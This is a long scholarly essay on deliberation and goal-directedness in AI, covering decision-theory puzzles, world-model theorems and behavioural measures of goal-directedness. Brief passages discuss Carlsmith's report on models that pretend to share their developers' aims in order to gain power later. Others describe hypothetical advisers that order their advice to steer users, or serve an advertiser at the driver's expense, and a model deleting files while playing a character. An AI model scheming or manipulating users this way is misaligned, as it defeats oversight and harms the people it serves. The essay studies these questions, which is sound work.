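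Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is lopsided, because it takes $10 by default and $5 only if it finds a proof. In a more even-handed version, which looks for proofs about both bills and takes the better one, the outcome depends on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies what that version must know for the argument to work. For instance, it must know that it would find a proof that $10 leads to $0 before any proof that $10 leads to something else. Without such knowledge, it cannot infer that it will find a proof from the fact that one exists. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a simpler diagnosis, which is that the program in effect follows the rule "if I can prove I will take the $5, I take it", even though a proof that it will do something is no reason to do it.

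The program seems to meet all four parts of the deliberation test, but its prediction for taking the $10 bill is faulty because it does not depend on the bill. An experimenter could show this by making the same action pay $1,000. The same proof would still be valid, so the program would still predict $0 and take the $5. So to represent an option properly, a system needs a prediction for it that changes when the consequences of the action change, even if the system never takes that action.

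### Repairs

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 if the program is certain not to take the action. A little uncertainty avoids dividing by zero but may give an absurd answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent then expects going right to be terrible, because it would be malfunctioning at the time. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same fault in agents that get their probabilities from a kind of betting market. A bet on what would follow from an action is void if the agent doesn't take the action, so a trader can make absurd bets about that action without losing money.

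One fix is to force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that its expectations are based on experience. This works in many cases, but a surprise action can have a different result from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a one-off theft, which could be profitable, but would reject an applicant who was disposed to steal.

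Vladimir Nesov proposed a different repair for the proof-based program. The program first checks whether it can prove that it will *not* take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proof wrong, so a sound formal system contains no such proof, and the bogus $0 can no longer arise this way. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, only a search order that amounts to playing chicken guarantees the best action. He still finds the method unappealing, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could, and because nobody has a straightforward version for probabilities.

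The most familiar repair ignores the reasons for the action altogether. In causal decision theory, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, one cuts the links between an action and whatever would bring it about, sets the action by hand, and works out what follows. Setting the program's action to "take $10" gives $10. The method does worse, they argue, when the surroundings contain a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other program cooperates, then:

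E(cooperate) = 2*p*

E(defect) = 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defecting looks better whatever the probability *p* that the other program cooperates, so both defect and get 1. But identical programs with identical inputs cannot act differently, and if both had cooperated, both would have got 2. Many decision theorists still think defection is rational here. Either way, the example shows that working out what an option would lead to requires deciding what else to hold fixed.

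Few existing programs have this problem. A chess program tries a move on a copy of the board and evaluates the result. It has no theory of its own code, so it cannot prove which move it will make. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't expect intelligent machines to take the $5. They use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how an agent that is part of the world should imagine acting otherwise. A person who knows they will take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five" and still choose correctly.

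### Predicting one's own choice

Some philosophers think an agent that is still deciding should have no opinion about how likely it is to take each option. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Those probabilities aren't used in the calculation. The commuter who compared −3 for walking with 0 for the bus needed the chance of rain, but not the chance of walking.

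Isaac Levi went further and held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. A rational deliberator is sure to choose something that the comparison permits, so if they could already assign probabilities to their acts, they would have to give zero to everything it rules out. They would then regard those acts as impossible, and there would have been nothing to compare. Another argument on this side is that bets, the usual way to measure degrees of belief, are a poor measure of what people expect to do themselves. If someone offers the commuter a ticket that pays $10 for walking, the commuter can win the $10 by walking. The price they would pay for the ticket therefore depends on how much they mind getting wet, and is weak evidence of what they expected to do.

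James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, replied that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs. He agreed that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify an act, but thought they were needed to explain how a decision brings the act about. Kapitan gives a case that also counts against a strict ban on such beliefs. Mr Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. and asks his secretary to remind him. At 2.44 p.m., no longer thinking of this plan, he starts wondering whether to play golf. He is deliberating, although he has a standing belief that he will go bowling, which he will readily confirm a minute later. Kapitan concludes that deliberators need only presume that they have not yet formed a belief about what they will do.

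Levi's argument assumes that the deliberator already knows how the comparison will come out, but deliberators rarely know this before they finish comparing. Spohn's narrower point still holds, that an agent risks the cosmic-ray mistake if it lets the probability of an action affect that action's score. But a program can store a forecast of its own output next to its scores without contradiction, and theorists have designed learning agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. So a probe that recovers a network's eventual move early in its processing does not by itself show that the later comparison has no effect, because the early signal might be a forecast that the comparison can still overturn.

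### Ties

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, make a different objection, that AI systems cannot break a tie between options the way agents can. They rely on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist. If the reasons on each side don't settle the choice, Chang thinks the person can *will* something to be a reason, such as a secret love of sequins, and so commit to the trapeze.

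Swanepoel and Corks draw their evidence about AI from ensembles of classifiers, groups of networks that vote on, say, whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. When the vote is tied, the ensemble may go by which animal was more common in its training data, or by how confident the networks were. If that fails, it may use an arbitrary rule, such as following the lowest-numbered network or one picked at random. Swanepoel and Corks compare this with a hiring manager who faces two equally good candidates and makes one candidate's membership of a debating club the deciding reason. They conclude that nothing in the ensemble corresponds to what the manager does.

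That may be true of the ensemble, but "dog" and "cat" are competing answers, and the networks do not predict what would happen if they gave one or the other. The ensemble would therefore fail the deliberation test before any tie arose. Its ties also differ from the choices that call for such commitments, which are between options "on a par". *AI-assisted rational decision-making* explains that these are not options one should be indifferent between. One more vote for "dog" would break a tie over the photograph, but a small pay rise for philosophers need not settle the choice of career.

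A fairer test would give a system that does predict results two evenly matched candidates and then change irrelevant details. If swapping the order of their files changes its choice, it was probably choosing by position. If it picks the debater and keeps favouring debaters in later ties, it is behaving like a manager who has adopted a reason. But a programmer could produce the same pattern with a few lines of code that find the first difference between tied candidates and store a weight for it. Either that program wills a reason, in which case the ability is easy to program, or willing a reason requires something we can't observe in a system's choices. Swanepoel and Corks seem to prefer the second answer, since they end by asking for a sense of self and grant that the manager's reason may look arbitrary to an observer.

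They also accept that people may pick at random when little is at stake, and someone who tosses a coin to choose a meal is still an agent. Even then, the comparison has already ruled out the worse meals, and the coin decides only between those that are left.

### What an experimenter may conclude

Van Inwagen described a man in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked but not which. Kapitan thinks the man can at least deliberate about which door to try. If he chooses the locked one, he has represented an option that was not available. An available option can also go unrepresented. A robot whose only rule is "turn left" may have motors that could turn it right, as an engineer can show by sending them the signal, but nothing in its program represents the right turn.

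With language models, it is easy to confuse the options a model considers with the options it has. A model may consider using a search tool that someone has disconnected, so its chain of thought isn't evidence that it could have searched. A record of its permissions might show that it could have deleted a file, even if that possibility played no part in its processing. Repeated sampling can mislead too. If a model refuses the same prompt in three runs out of ten, refusing is available to it, but in each run it may have represented only the answer it gave.

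A single intervention can sometimes show both that an option was available to a system and that the system represented it. If an experimenter makes a robot predict a worse result from turning left and the robot turns right instead, then the right turn was available. The robot probably represented it too, unless it turns right by default whenever left looks bad. To rule that out, the experimenter has to keep the prediction for the left turn the same and change what lies to the right.

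## Goals without deliberation and deliberation without goals

Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* argues that people often act for reasons without deliberating. In one example, Pete sees thick clouds over the house and takes an umbrella out of habit, without weighing anything up. In another, Sue jumps into a river because a child is drowning and there is no time to weigh pros and cons. Both are plainly trying to bring something about. If neither compared any options, then a system can have a goal and still fail the deliberation test.

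### Deciding whether to decide

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that at least some actions done for reasons must be like this. Their argument is a regress:

1. Deliberating is itself an action. People can choose to do it, a manager can order an employee to do it, and alcohol makes people worse at it, just as it makes them worse at driving.
2. People deliberate for reasons.
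3. Suppose that every action done for a reason requires earlier deliberation about that action.
4. Then anyone who deliberates must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series, so nobody could ever begin to act for a reason.
6. People do act for reasons, so the supposition in step 3 is false.

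A commuter who compares walking with taking the bus did not first deliberate about whether to compare them. Some process that was neither deliberate nor voluntary started the comparison, and for a good reason, since rain was likely. Arpaly and Schroeder think that once we admit such processes exist, we can recognise them everywhere. On this view, deliberation is a tool that helps people in difficult cases, not the source of their ability to act for reasons. The reviewer of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this regress argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents still have several defences.

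Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had already used a similar regress against the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers the rule it follows. People can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, so by the same standard, considering it intelligently would need an earlier act of considering. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to apply maxims would not help him. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about printed instructions, which are useless to someone who doesn't know how to use a screwdriver. At least some skills must therefore work without instructions.

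Ryle's chess player also bears on the control condition, because it shows that even the clearest case of deliberation ends in a step that is not deliberation. After a chess program scores its moves, it still has to play the one with the highest score, which may take a single line of code. If that step needed a further comparison, the program would never move.

### Possible and involuntary deliberation

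One reply to the regress is to require a disposition rather than actual deliberation. Schlosser says he knows of nobody who thinks that acting for a reason always takes conscious deliberation. As a first approximation, he proposes that people take a consideration as a reason if they would offer it when asked to justify the action. Pete, for example, would say he took the umbrella because it looked like rain. This may be a good start on an account of acting for reasons, but it can't show that having a goal requires passing the deliberation test. Pete still fails the control condition, because a comparison he never made can't have caused him to take the umbrella. Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that the regress returns if actions get their reasons from merely possible deliberation.

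A better reply is that deliberating isn't always an action. A chess program's code starts a search whenever its turn comes, without the program deciding to search, so step 1 is false of it and the regress never begins. Pete's brain might also compare getting wet with carrying an umbrella in a fraction of a second, without his noticing. Ryle's argument doesn't rule this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, his target was the idea that people must consider instructions to guide their actions, and his argument doesn't extend to unspoken mental states of grasping a proposition.

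This makes the deliberation test coherent, but it turns "Pete compared two options" into a claim about his brain that someone would have to check, because we can't infer it from the fact that he took the umbrella for a reason. This view also weakens the case for requiring a comparison. Christine Korsgaard, who defends a related requirement, imagines a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. She argues that people whose beliefs and desires simply cause the correct action are no more rational than he is, unless they recognise the reason and this recognition moves them. But if the recognition can happen automatically and still be the person's own, it is hard to see why an automatic action could not also be the person's own.

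Even bacteria act toward goals in the broad sense, so goal-directed action in that sense does not require deliberation. Deliberation might still be necessary for pursuing many different goals in a complicated world.

### Tables and interpolation

Adlam and colleagues think so, because a full table of best actions would be impossibly large. A system could avoid storing one by interpolating, or estimating the best action in a new case from similar old ones. They reply that features of an environment can interact in ways that interpolation misses.

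The walk to campus can illustrate this. A dry walk is worth +5 and a wet one −5, as before. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1, so that a dry walk with an umbrella is worth +4. A system that has learned these three values might treat rain as a loss of 10 and an umbrella as a loss of 1, and add them up. For a walk in the rain with an umbrella it gets:

5 − 10 − 1 = −6

The bus is worth 0, so the system takes it. But the umbrella keeps the rain off, so the walk is really worth +4. A system that represents what umbrellas do gets this right the first time. A programmer could instead store a correction for the pair "rain and umbrella", but thirty yes-or-no facts form 435 pairs, and some interactions involve more than two facts.

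This is a good argument that a world model helps in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't show that every successful system has one, because a system might already have encountered all the combinations that matter. To support that more general claim, Adlam and colleagues rely on a machine learning theorem. They take it to show that a large enough network, trained on sufficiently complex data from a structured environment, must in effect use a causal model of that environment.

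### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, anyone who can query a sufficiently capable and versatile agent can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices.

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. There are at least two actions. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
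- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the lift, then at the next step reach the loading bay", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*.
- The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

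A world model here means a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state, then the policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose a delivery robot gets up a slippery ramp with probability 0.8. If its failure rate is 0.2 for goals of depth 101, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.063. At depth 401, the limit falls to 0.032. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 also has a limit of 0.063 if it keeps to that rate up to depth 801, so deeper goals can make up for a higher failure rate.

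The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the robot must try the ramp ten times, returning to the bottom after each attempt. Before it starts, it can press a green button and then have to succeed at most *r* times, or press a red button and then have to succeed more than *r* times. The experimenter offers this choice for each whole number *r* from 0 to 10. If the robot's success rate is 0.8, red is the better choice when *r* is 7, because the chance of more than seven successes is 0.68, and green is better when *r* is 8, because the chance of at most eight is 0.62. An experimenter who knows nothing about the ramp, but sees the robot switch from red to green at 8, can infer that its success rate is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the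 estimate less precise.

The theorem covers agents that are competent at all goals up to a given depth, but the proof uses only *n* goals of this peculiar kind. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents on recordings of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

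Richens and colleagues prove that no comparable result holds for agents that optimize only for the next step. If a policy is optimal for every goal that the next state settles, but may be poor at longer-term goals, we cannot use it to estimate, even roughly, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It can therefore be perfect at a broad class of simple goals without containing a world model in this sense.

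Agents that pursue a single goal fall in between. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* considers policies that maximise one reward, which depends only on the state. In almost every environment, such a policy has to take the right action in every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy therefore provides about 46 bits of information about the environment, enough to specify the right action in each state. The transition probabilities are real numbers, so specifying them exactly would take infinitely many bits. A delivery robot that does one job well may therefore contain very little information about its environment.

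### A model that nobody consults

The theorem establishes that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose an engineer calculates the best answers to the ramp questions from an accurate model, loads them into the robot as a table and deletes the model. The table's eleven rows give "red" for *r* from 0 to 7 and "green" for *r* from 8 to 10. An experimenter could still recover a success rate of about 0.8 from the robot's choices, but no row contains that number, and the robot predicts nothing when it presses a button. After pressing the button, it only has to keep going back to the ramp, whichever colour it chose.

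Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. They aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the beliefs the agent acts on. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need". Adlam and colleagues therefore read too much into the result when they conclude that a network must be using a causal model. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can handle every goal in their setting without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Extraction may also miss the knowledge of an agent that has a good model but plans badly.

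The gap is easier to see in a follow-up paper, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Goldie and Richens, 2026), which extracts world models from agents that store a value for each action, as one of the delivery robots did. Values learned under many different rewards reveal much more than a single pair of values, which reveals little. Suppose that turning left takes a robot to the mail room with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it at the depot. If the mail room is worth 10, the depot is worth 0 and the robot's stored value for left is 8, then 10*p* = 8, so *p* is 0.8. With more possible destinations, an investigator needs values for more rewards to have enough equations.

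In one experiment, researchers extracted a model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm and had been trained only to reach positions. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these were close to optimal at goals that concerned the arm's velocity. The information in the model was therefore good enough to plan with, but the original agent may never have used it.

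Having a world model is weak evidence that a system deliberates. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model. The deliberation test requires a model that makes predictions for particular options when the system acts.

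### How far the theorem reaches

Other researchers have relaxed the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose partly at random and do not see the whole state. Partly random choices still reveal the agent's environment, but the estimates are less precise and the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle partial observation differently, by letting the experimenter reset the environment and query the agent again.

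In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the idea of an agent that is competent at everything. They prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and responds only to its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete each subgoal is about 95% less likely to complete 300 in a row. This undermines the idea of a uniformly capable agent more than it undermines the earlier proof, which needs only a small family of goals.

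They instead certify one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what the login button does, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. For a transition probability of 0.8, a depth of 10 and a failure rate of 0.01, their limit on the error is 0.048, compared with 0.19 in the original theorem. But their algorithm needs the true probability as an input to check the agent's choices against, which makes it less useful for finding out what an agent knows about an environment that people don't understand.

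Under certain conditions, then, competence requires information about consequences. This doesn't make deliberation necessary, because the agent could have worked out the consequences, in effect, during training instead of as it acts.

### Advice

The opposite question is whether a system that deliberates must have a goal. A route planner on a phone compares a bridge that takes 20 minutes with a tunnel that takes 30, and lists the bridge first. It seems to pass the deliberation test, because it represents alternatives, predicts their results, and orders its list by comparing them. But the bridge and the tunnel are the driver's options, since the planner can't drive. The planner's only options are the orders in which it could list the routes, and it doesn't predict what either order would lead to.

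A robot taxi could run the same software and then drive the route it picked. The taxi and the planner both serve a goal that a person chose, so the source of the goal doesn't distinguish them. The difference is that the taxi's predictions are about its own actions, and it takes one of those actions after comparing them. If an engineer connected the planner to a steering wheel, the comparison would stay the same, but the combined machine would have options because it could drive to the destination and take another road when one closed.

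A planner that only gives advice could also have options, namely the different orders in which it can list the routes. Suppose a driver distrusts the app and always takes the second route on the list. An ordinary planner keeps listing the bridge first because it is faster, so the driver takes the tunnel. A planner that compared the results of its own lists would put the tunnel first, and the driver would take the bridge. It would be pursuing the driver's early arrival by influencing which route the driver takes. An advertiser could build a similar planner that orders routes to bring people past certain shops, serving the advertiser's goal at the driver's expense.

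A language model that lists the pros and cons of a job in another city is usually more like the ordinary planner. Moving and staying are the user's options, and the predictions are about the user's life. Schlosser's account allows that a person, too, may offer a consideration as a reason in discussion, perhaps because they know it is socially accepted, without giving it weight in their own practical reasoning. Producing good reasons for moving is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying to bring about a move.

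An experimenter could look for such an aim by keeping the facts about the job fixed and telling the model in some runs that the user follows advice, and in others that the user tends to do the opposite. A model that only informs people should give much the same list each time, apart from tone. If it argues for the job to the first user and against it to the second, so that both would take it, it is choosing its words for their effect on the decision. If the user gives the model access to an email account and asks it to accept or decline, its comparison can lead it to send an acceptance letter, much as the planner's comparison can turn a steering wheel.

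### Characters

Suppose a user asks a language model for a story about a burglar. The burglar considers the front door and the kitchen window, expects a dog behind the door, and climbs through the window. The text contains two options, predictions, a comparison and an action that follows from it. The comparison may even affect which action the model writes, because the model produces each word based on the words before it. If an experimenter moves the dog to the kitchen halfway through the story, the burglar will probably choose the door.

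An intervention of this kind shows that one part of the story controls another, though it would seem to confirm the control condition. The model's own possible actions are continuations of the text, and it may write "door" or "window" without having predicted what would happen in the world as a result. The burglar has a goal only within the story. If the model has a goal of its own, it might be to write a coherent story, and the burglar's deliberation would be poor evidence even for that.

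The case changes if someone connects the text to equipment. Suppose the story is about a system administrator who decides which files to delete, and a program executes every command the administrator types. The character's comparison of options now determines which real files are deleted. If the model keeps finding new commands when old ones fail, the combined system is goal-directed, even though the model is playing a part.

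It may still matter whether the goal comes from the prompt or from the model's training. If a different prompt produces an administrator who guards every file, the goal depends on the prompt, and changing the prompt would be enough to remove it. If the model tends to delete files whichever character it plays, the goal more likely comes from its training. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by varying the character and keeping the equipment the same.

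### Behaviour or structure

The table of ramp answers behaves like a planner but does no planning, while the burglar story contains a plan that nobody carries out. A similar contrast appears in AI safety, where researchers debate whether to define goal-directedness by what a system does or by how it works.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, defended the first view in a 2020 post, *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*. People worry about goal-directed AI because of what it will do. On this view, two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, whatever is inside them. If one pursues power by searching a tree of plans and the other by looking up its moves, people have the same reason to fear both. Others have since proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness based only on behaviour.

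The usual objection is that testers see a system in only a small sample of possible situations and want to know what it will do in the rest. Two systems can behave identically throughout the sample and differently outside it, as the searching robot and the robot with stored values did when the 6-point parcel disappeared. A purely behavioural definition also risks including Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap.

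The two sides disagree less than the title of Shimi's post suggests. A behavioural definition can describe the behaviour people worry about, and knowing a system's structure helps them predict it. If a network compares predicted results, there is reason to expect it to find new routes to the same outcome when someone blocks the old one. Showing only that the network *contains* the relevant information, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues does, would give a weaker reason. As Shimi's view implies, the table and the planner can be equally dangerous in the situations the table covers, but the objection shows why a tester should still want to know which one is in the machine.

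### Planning as one component

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, lists six traits instead of a single criterion for agency. Each comes in degrees, and together they make a system more of an agent. Two of them, planning and consequentialism, cover most of the deliberation test. Planning means considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, and consequentialism means choosing between them by the value of their outcomes. The other four are self-awareness (understanding that one is part of the world and affects it), scale (sensitivity to effects that are large or far in the future), coherence (internal unity in carrying out the plan judged best), and flexibility (adapting plans as circumstances change).

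The simulating heating controller passed the deliberation test, which made the test seem too easy to pass. Ngo's list helps here because the controller scores well on consequentialism but very low on planning and scale. It considers only two plans of one step each, and it looks only one hour ahead. The route planner on the phone considers far more plans than the controller but cannot carry any of them out. A network could also fall short on coherence, for example if one part computes the results of future moves and another part overrides them.

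Ngo doesn't assign weights to the six traits, so two people could agree on a system's score for each one and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. This is a drawback for a law that needs a yes-or-no answer. Someone assessing risk may not need that answer, because the traits matter for different reasons. A system that considers thousands of plans for the next hour raises different concerns from one that considers two plans for the next ten years.

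### Clean and messy goals

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, examines whether training might produce a model that pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness, and the difference affects where an investigator should look. In what he calls clean goal-directedness, a system has a goal and a separate general ability to work out how to achieve goals. In the messy kind, the goal and the means of pursuing it are mixed together in a set of drives and rules of thumb.

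The delivery robot that searches its map is clean because its rewards are in one place. If an engineer makes the 2-point parcel worth 20, the robot changes its route, timing and anything else that depends on the total. A messy robot might have one habit of turning towards busy corridors, another of avoiding ramps when its battery is low, and a short search that runs only when two habits conflict. It could deliver nearly as many parcels, but no single number in it represents the value of a delivery, so the engineer would have to adjust many parts to give it a new aim. Carlsmith is interested in the difference partly because training might turn a clean model into a schemer with a small change to its goal, while a messy model could need more rebuilding.

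Pete and Sue suggest that people are fairly messy. They deliberate at times, but much of their behaviour comes from habits and skills, which often serve the same ends. A test for one comparison behind every action would fit the clean robot but miss much of what makes a messy system effective. An experimenter who overwrites a stored prediction in a messy network and sees no change in its behaviour may only have found a part that was idle at the time. To show that the network lacks the goal, the experimenter would have to block its usual route to the outcome and find that it doesn't look for another.

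## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when this helps to predict it, suggests a way to measure goal-directedness without looking inside the system. An investigator predicts the system's choices with and without assuming that it is pursuing some goal, then measures how much the assumption improves the predictions.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that scores each outcome by how good it is.

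1. For every average utility that a system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies serve as models of noisy optimizers, from useless to perfect.
2. Choose whichever of them best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a predictor that gives every action the same probability.

"Most random" means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does by the candidate goal. Because the models include poor optimizers, a system doesn't have to be good at reaching a goal to count as pursuing it. In symbols, the score of a policy π is:

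MEG(π) = max over *q* of E[ Σ (ln *q*(action) − ln(1/*n*)) ]

Each *q* is one of the noisy optimizers, and *q*(action) is the probability that *q* gave to the action the system took. Σ sums over the system's decisions, E averages over its behaviour, and *n* is the number of available actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

### A mouse at a fork

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that can see whether cheese lies to its left or right. The two positions are equally likely, and the mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1.

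For a single decision, a noisy optimizer chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β expresses how reliably it optimizes. At 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more consistently. For the mouse's choice this gives:

*q*(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The best predictor of this mouse is the one that also turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability for the mouse's actual turns is:

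(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) = −0.50

A coin toss scores ln(1/2) = −0.69 whatever the mouse does. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference:

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats

The mouse's goal-directedness score is ln 2 minus the entropy of its choice. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that turns at random scores 0.

One can read the score as the average amount of evidence, per decision, that the mouse is after the cheese rather than turning at random. Ten turns by the 80% mouse provide about 1.9 nats, which typically multiplies the odds that it is after the cheese rather than turning at random by about seven. Larger problems offer more chances to collect this evidence, so the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of actions available at each.

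The score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If cheese were worth +2 and no cheese −2, the best-fitting β would halve and the score would stay at 0.19. A cruder method that kept β at 1 would make a mouse look more goal-directed just because the utilities had been doubled.

A mouse that turns away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. This makes sense if the score is meant to show whether the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, since consistent avoidance is as unlikely by chance as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign in such cases for those who would rather count the mouse as working against the goal.

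### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The investigator then chooses some target variables, scores every utility function that depends only on them, and keeps the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. The first two score 0.19 and the third scores 0, so the highest score is 0.19.

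The score depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target is the side of the maze where the mouse ends up, the same mouse scores 0, because it goes left half the time. If the target is instead the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little.

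Both versions of the measure were tested in Cliff World, a 4-by-10 grid. A policy has to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 nats against the actual reward, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. A search over many utility functions found ones that fitted these policies much better, with scores of 26.1 and 2.9 respectively.

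In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. The score against the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that the policy is pursuing it. The search over utility functions kept finding scores between 32 and 35, because the policies still headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that behaviour better. With one square, however, the search found only 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the actual reward. The search can therefore miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

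MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant target only through an intermediate variable, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. For example, if a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's events, any goal-directedness towards that outcome must also show up in its score for those events. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, but it also means that a high score for an outcome doesn't show whether the system wants it for its own sake.

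### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, which is an easy opponent to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a simple mechanism instead. They describe a system as a device if a rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs, and as an agent if it acts, with some errors, to maximize a utility function. They start by giving the two descriptions equal probability. If M(agent) and M(device) are the probabilities that each kind of description gives to the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule yields:

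P(agent) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

One test system is a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The odds for an agent were even higher, at nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it was difficult to explain unless the triangle was heading there.

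Another triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device description fitted better when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, but the agent description fitted far better when they allowed occasional changes of goal. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent and device the observer considers. The method also has to classify everything as one or the other, so a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps came out as a device with probability 0.92, although neither description predicted its movement well.

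### Goals drawn at random

Some goal can be found to fit the behaviour of even a bottle cap, so a measure of goal-directedness needs a way to discount far-fetched goals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) do this by calculating the probability of getting a policy by drawing a goal at random and optimizing for it, then dividing that by the probability of drawing the same policy directly from the set of all policies.

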